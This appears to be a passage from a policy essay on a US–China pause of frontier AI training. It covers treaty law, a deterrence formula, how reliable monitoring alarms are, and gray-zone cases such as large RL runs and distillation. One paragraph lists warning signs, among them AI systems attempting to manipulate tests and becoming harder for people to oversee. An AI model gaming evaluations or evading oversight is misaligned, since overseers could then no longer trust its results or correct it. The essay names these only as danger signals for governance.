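Rapid algorithmic progress would not easily justify withdrawing from a treaty. Article 62 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties lets a state withdraw after a fundamental change of circumstances, but only if the parties did not foresee the change, and training methods are widely expected to improve. Finke thinks a more likely ground for withdrawal would be a country outside the agreement gaining a realistic chance of overtaking those inside it.

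### Pledges without legal force

Two governments might prefer a political statement to a treaty because it is quicker to make and easier to leave. The International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, is drafting guidance on such agreements. The chair of its drafting committee explains that the provisional text covers written agreements that "as such" create no rights or obligations under international law (Fife (2026), in *Non-Legally Binding International Agreements*). A clause stating that an agreement isn't binding is normally enough to show this, unless other provisions contradict it. Calling the document a memorandum of understanding does not determine whether it is binding.

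Oyarzabal (2026), a member of the Commission, distinguishes non-binding agreements from purely political declarations, such as those in a joint communiqué. A non-binding agreement contains mutual commitments. It has more force than a communiqué and may have "some low degree of soft law normativity", meaning that it influences how states ought to behave without obliging them.

Articles 18, 31 and 60 of the Vienna Convention don't apply to a political pledge between governments, because it isn't a treaty. Either side can resume training whenever it likes without breaking the law, so neither has to prove a material breach first. The Convention covers only treaties between states, so it doesn't apply to pledges between companies either. The International Law Commission deliberately left private entities out of its draft.

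The three judgments remain useful for political pledges, because a government that resumes training still has to justify that decision to allies, voters and future negotiating partners. Its case is stronger if it can show that the other side exceeded a limit than if it can only argue that the other side violated the spirit of the pledge.

Non-binding documents could also make a treaty clearer. According to Fife, some members of the Commission stressed that an agreement doesn't have to be binding to help interpret a treaty. The parties to a pause could therefore keep a list of examples they agree are allowed or forbidden, and update it every few months without ratifying anything.

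### When cheating pays

The law determines when a party may leave a pause, but a party's incentives have more influence on whether it stays. The prisoner's dilemma that Axios describes has a single round, in which each side does better by carrying on. A pause has many rounds, and a party that cheats in one of them can lose the benefits of all the later ones. Complying is the better choice if

T − R ≤ q × δ × (R − P) / (1 − δ)

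where

- R is a party's payoff in each period while both sides comply
- T is its payoff in a period when it cheats and the other side complies
- P is its payoff in each period after the pause has collapsed
- q is the probability that the other side detects the cheating and ends the pause
- δ is the value of the next period relative to the present one, which is lower if the party is impatient or doubts that the pause will last

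The left side is the temptation, or what a party gains by cheating once, and the right side is its expected loss. If the other party catches it, the cheater gets P instead of R in every later period, and the weights on those periods, δ + δ² + δ³ + …, add up to δ / (1 − δ).

With R = 3, P = 1 and δ = 0.9, a side caught cheating loses 18, so the condition becomes T − R ≤ 18q. If the temptation, T − R, is 1, a detection probability of only about 0.06 is enough to deter cheating. If it is 10, the probability must be about 0.56. If it exceeds 18, even certain detection does not deter cheating.

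Weak monitoring may be enough to deter gray-zone work that yields small gains, such as a single architecture experiment. A developer might give up a small advantage if it thought there was a 6 percent chance that an employee would report the work. Deterring work that yields large gains, such as months of secret RL, requires monitoring that detects it more than half the time.

However, small gains can add up. Suppose a developer runs ten forbidden experiments in one period, each with a temptation of 1 and an independent detection probability of 1/18. No single experiment is worth the risk. But together they bring a gain of 10 against an expected loss of 7.8, because the chance that the rival discovers at least one is only 44 percent. Inspectors should therefore look for research programs instead of judging each experiment by itself.

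The formula makes several assumptions that favor the pause. One is that a party caught cheating ends up no better off than if it had complied until the collapse. In AI, the cheater keeps its better methods and models. If this lead raises its P from 1 to 2, it loses 9 instead of 18 when caught. Deterring a temptation of 1 then requires a detection probability of 0.11, and even certain detection would not deter a temptation of 10.

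A pause that is short or has a fixed end date is harder to keep. If δ is 0.5 because a party expects the pause to end soon, it loses only 2 if caught cheating. In the last period before a known end date, a party that cheats has no future cooperation to lose. Finke warns that developers who expect an agreement to expire could spend the last part of it preparing for a surge.

The condition also fails if R is no greater than P. A government that believes it will win the race may prefer the race to the pause, and then it has nothing to lose by cheating.

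Outside penalties can help by making a collapse more damaging. If neither side can switch off the other's chips, Finke expects compliance to depend mainly on reputation, which matters more while countries still gain from trade. The law scholar Peter Salib wants the United States to be ready to threaten severe trade restrictions to get a mutual deal (Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*). Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, argues for making cheating detectable and damaging enough to the cheater that compliance becomes rational. Wagman, who once led Israel's anti-money-laundering authority, doesn't think this requires trust or perfect verification.

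### What an alarm proves

The formula also assumes that inspectors never accuse an honest party. Suppose a government thinks its rival has a 10 percent chance of violating the pause. The government's monitoring detects 80 percent of violations but raises a false alarm in 20 percent of cases where the rival is complying. In 1,000 such situations, 100 involve a violation and set off 80 alarms, while the other 900 set off 180. Only 80 of the 260 alarms are real, so an alarm raises the probability of a violation from 10 to about 31 percent.

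More than two out of three accusations would then be wrong. If monitoring results came in once a month and the government left the pause at the first alarm, a pause that both sides were honoring would have only a 7 percent chance of lasting a year.

If a more suspicious government started at 50 percent, the same alarm would raise its suspicion to 80 percent, and it would draw a different conclusion. Each government could be reasoning correctly and still think the other was acting in bad faith.

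Requiring several independent signs reduces the problem. If a power sensor, a code review and an employee interview each have the error rates above, all three will indicate a violation in 51 percent of actual violations and 0.8 percent of honest cases. When all three do, the probability of a violation is 88 percent, and an honest pause has a 91 percent chance of surviving a year. But 51 percent is slightly below the detection rate needed to deter a temptation of 10. The signs also have to be independent, and two sensors on the same power cable would tend to make the same mistakes.

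A single alarm should therefore lead to a request for an explanation or an inspection. A government could also begin by suspending only the part of the agreement that was violated. If it had good evidence of forbidden RL, for example, it could resume its own RL while maintaining its pause on large pretraining runs. This would remove the cheater's advantage without ending the whole pause.

### Two years of obeying the rules

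A party that pauses only its large pretraining runs can still gain a lot in two years. The table extends the ranges from the earlier sections.

| Activity | Possible gain in two years | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic research | Methods 4 to 100 times as efficient | No large pretraining run can use them until the pause ends |
| Post-training | Compute-equivalent gains above 5 for most techniques, above 20 for some | Works best on tasks that a computer can check |
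| Distillation by the follower | Closes a gap of about four months | Little help beyond the teacher's level |
| Distillation by the leader | About ten times as much text from the same chips | Adds no new abilities |
| Inference scaling | A hundredfold budget per task replaces 10 to 100 times more training | Happens once, and weak answer-checking reduces it |
| Buying chips | About 6.8 times the computing capacity | Chip supply, electricity and money |

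The gains from research, post-training and inference cannot be meaningfully multiplied together, though doing so would give a total between 200 and 200,000. Some estimates of algorithmic progress already include post-training. RL often works by teaching a model to reason for longer, so part of its gain is also a gain from inference. The estimates also come from different tests, and a large gain in mathematics does not multiply a gain in summarizing documents. Even similar improvements overlap, as Gundlach and colleagues found when they combined changes to one small model.

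Post-training and inference scaling help during the pause, while better methods and extra chips matter most when large runs resume. If training compute grew by its usual factor of 4.1 a year and algorithmic efficiency by a factor of 3, the first run after a two-year pause could have about 150 times the effective compute of the last run before it.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates how much a pretraining pause alone would delay dangerous capabilities. In the AI Futures Project's model, Anthropic's six-week delay pushes them back by a median of only two to three days, because research continues. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect. If the model is roughly right, continued research makes up for more than 90 percent of the delay, whereas Amodei expects continued research and development to recover far less than all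 of the lost time. Lifland and Amodei may be measuring different things, since a company can fall behind schedule on its next AI model without much delaying the automation of research. The AI Futures Project's model also depends heavily on the assumption that AI will speed up its own development. Lifland's figure can't simply be scaled up to a two-year pause, because a pause that long would run into more of the limits in the table.

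### Where people would draw the line

Lifland concludes that research on AI capabilities also has to stop as soon as possible. Stopping would buy time and show China that the United States was serious about a deal. If negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race, American companies would resume, but only as fast as they needed to stay ahead. Lifland expects that making the risk very small will take many years, far longer than the American lead over China, so a domestic slowdown can't be enough. Finke likewise writes that a limit on training computation alone "will not pause AI development".

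The evidence on waiting periods supports them. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the AI Futures Project's model and found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. Even a 60-day wait would gain only about four months, because companies would continue their research with an only slightly worse AI model. Their calculation is separate from Lifland's but uses the same model, so it isn't independent evidence.

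A research ban makes the least visible activity a breach, so some researchers would cheat undetected and inspectors would accuse some honest ones. Lifland prefers to cap the computation that companies use for AI research, which inspectors could measure without judging every idea. Small secret experiments would still escape such a cap.

Amodei would let much more continue. He wrote in September that pacing should make companies take enough time to align and safeguard their models, without halting technical progress. Customers use existing models for medicine, science and ordinary business. Stopping that use would sacrifice its benefits, and the models would still exist. It would also lower R in the formula, so each side would have less reason to maintain the pause. A pause can let customers use existing models and still ban capability research, as it would under the AI Futures Project's rule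 that all computation must serve outside customers. Product improvements such as faster chip software are harder cases because they also let a company run more research agents.

Wagman would let development continue until agreed warning signs appear. These might include AI doing more AI research on its own, more sophisticated attempts to manipulate tests, or rapid progress toward dangerous biological or cyber abilities. If these signs showed danger approaching faster than safeguards could improve, the parties would slow or stop specified work before a model reached a dangerous level. The same rule would apply whether a gain came from RL or pretraining, and the parties would give up only work that increased the danger.

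Lifland is skeptical of letting thresholds and safety judgments set the pace, because the science of risk assessment is too weak to avoid contested decisions. Finke thinks capability limits are possible in principle but doesn't know of definitions that would survive deliberate attempts to get around them. Two rivals would have strong reasons to try. Wagman's list partly allows for this by also including methods that make AI systems harder for people to oversee and unusual increases in computing. These are easier to observe than capability, but relying on them brings back the ambiguity about what a busy data center is doing.

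Others think rivals could not maintain a pause at all. The University of Technology Sydney's *The US and China cannot slow the AI race* (2026) takes this view, but argues that the United States has a national security interest in making AI safer even if it doesn't trust China or slow its own development. Amodei also calls a pause infeasible. On this view, a vague rule would give each side an excuse to leave the pause and a reason to suspect the other, and governments would do better to cooperate on narrower safety measures.

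Past arms treaties give this argument some support. Several countries violated the letter or spirit of the 1922 Washington Naval Treaty, which limited the size and guns of warships, and Japan later gave notice to end it. Even precise rules have not prevented disputes. Russia suspended its participation in New START, a nuclear treaty with an elaborate verification system, and accused the United States of not complying. But Finke, who surveys these agreements, considers the naval treaty relatively successful.

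The skeptics are most persuasive about a pause on "AI progress" that leaves the details to good faith. A cap on large training runs, with a list of approved and forbidden activities, would give the parties fewer judgments to argue about, so the skeptics' case against it is weaker. This narrower pause would leave some progress unrestricted, but it might last longer than a broader agreement that the two sides interpreted differently.

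### Five cases

The table shows how the three judgments apply to a pause agreement that bans only new pretraining runs above 10^24 FLOP. The agreement's preamble states that its purpose is to delay dangerous capabilities while safety research catches up.

| Case | Under the text | Effect on the purpose | Reasonable response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small architecture study | Lawful | Very small by itself | None |
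| Large RL run | Lawful | May defeat it | Demand talks and a limit, or match the run |
| Distillation by the trailing side | Lawful | Depends on the abilities copied | None, unless they are dangerous |
| Surge in inference | Lawful | Depends on what it is for | Ask for an explanation |
| Safety training that raises capability | Lawful | Mixed | Accept if the developer declares and tests it |

None of the five violates the agreement's text, so none would release the other side from its obligations under Article 60. With a pause this narrow, the parties would often argue about purpose but could rarely prove a violation.

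In a small architecture study, a team might train several small models on eight H100s for four days, using about 10^21 FLOP, to see whether a new network layer saves computation. The expected gain is small, and outsiders could hardly detect the experiment. Treating it as defection would make almost every AI researcher a suspect. But a program of thousands of such studies could make the first model trained after the pause far more powerful. If the parties want to prevent that, they should limit the total computation used for research rather than restrict individual studies.

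**A large RL run.** A developer spends 3 × 10^23 FLOP training an existing model to write software and carry out AI research. At 10 percent of peak speed, 10,000 H100s would need three and a half days. The run is legal and can't reasonably be called pretraining. But if it brings the model close to a capability that the pause was meant to delay, it defeats the pause's purpose more directly than most other gray-zone work. Developers may also be strongly tempted to try it, so deterrence would require a high detection rate, which no published test has yet shown for RL. On-site inspectors like those AI Frontiers recommends would have a better chance of detecting the run than remote sensors. The parties should write a limit on RL into the agreement before the pause begins, because afterwards the side with the better RL program has no reason to accept one.

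**Distillation by the trailing side.** A developer four months behind trains its model on answers from the leader's model. Catching up does not raise the frontier, and any breach of the leader's terms of use is separate from the pause. Salib argues that China won't accept a pacing deal that keeps it permanently in second place, so a leader who treats all catch-up as defection may end up without a deal. However, distillation would defeat the purpose stated in this preamble if the trailing developer's model acquired a dangerous ability without the safeguards of the leader's model. Inspectors would have to test the trailing developer's model to find out whether it had.

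A surge in inference is weak evidence of defection because it is common among honest companies too. If one side's data centers suddenly use twice as much power, with no sign of training, the developer may have gained customers or put thousands of agents to work on AI research. Suppose a surge occurs in 80 percent of cases in which a developer is secretly using agents for such research, and in 60 percent of other cases. A 10 percent suspicion then rises only to 13 percent. The rival could ask what share of the computation served outside customers, and could reasonably object if the developer refused to provide evidence. If agents are doing the research that the parties wanted to slow, their work defeats the purpose of the pause, but a government that cares about this should ask for a limit on internal use instead of waiting for power use to rise.

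**Safety training that raises capability.** A developer might use RL to make a model follow instructions and report its own mistakes, and the model might also become better at AI research. This work serves the pause's purpose, because safety researchers need to test their methods on real models, but the capability gain may undermine that purpose. The developer's intention is a poor test of defection, since rivals can't observe it and safety and capability teams share skills. Rojas, for example, says that members of the Anthropic teams dedicated to pushing the frontier are moving to alignment projects.

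The parties could base the safety exemption on conditions that inspectors can check, as Shih and colleagues recommend for AI governance goals in general, rather than on the developer's motives. The developer would announce the run, its aim and its planned computation in advance, and outside evaluators would test the model before and after. If scores on AI research or hacking rose by more than an agreed margin, the developer would have to keep the new version out of its own research until both sides approved it. The parties would treat a reported gain as an accident to manage, but hiding the run or using the stronger model without approval would breach the agreement.
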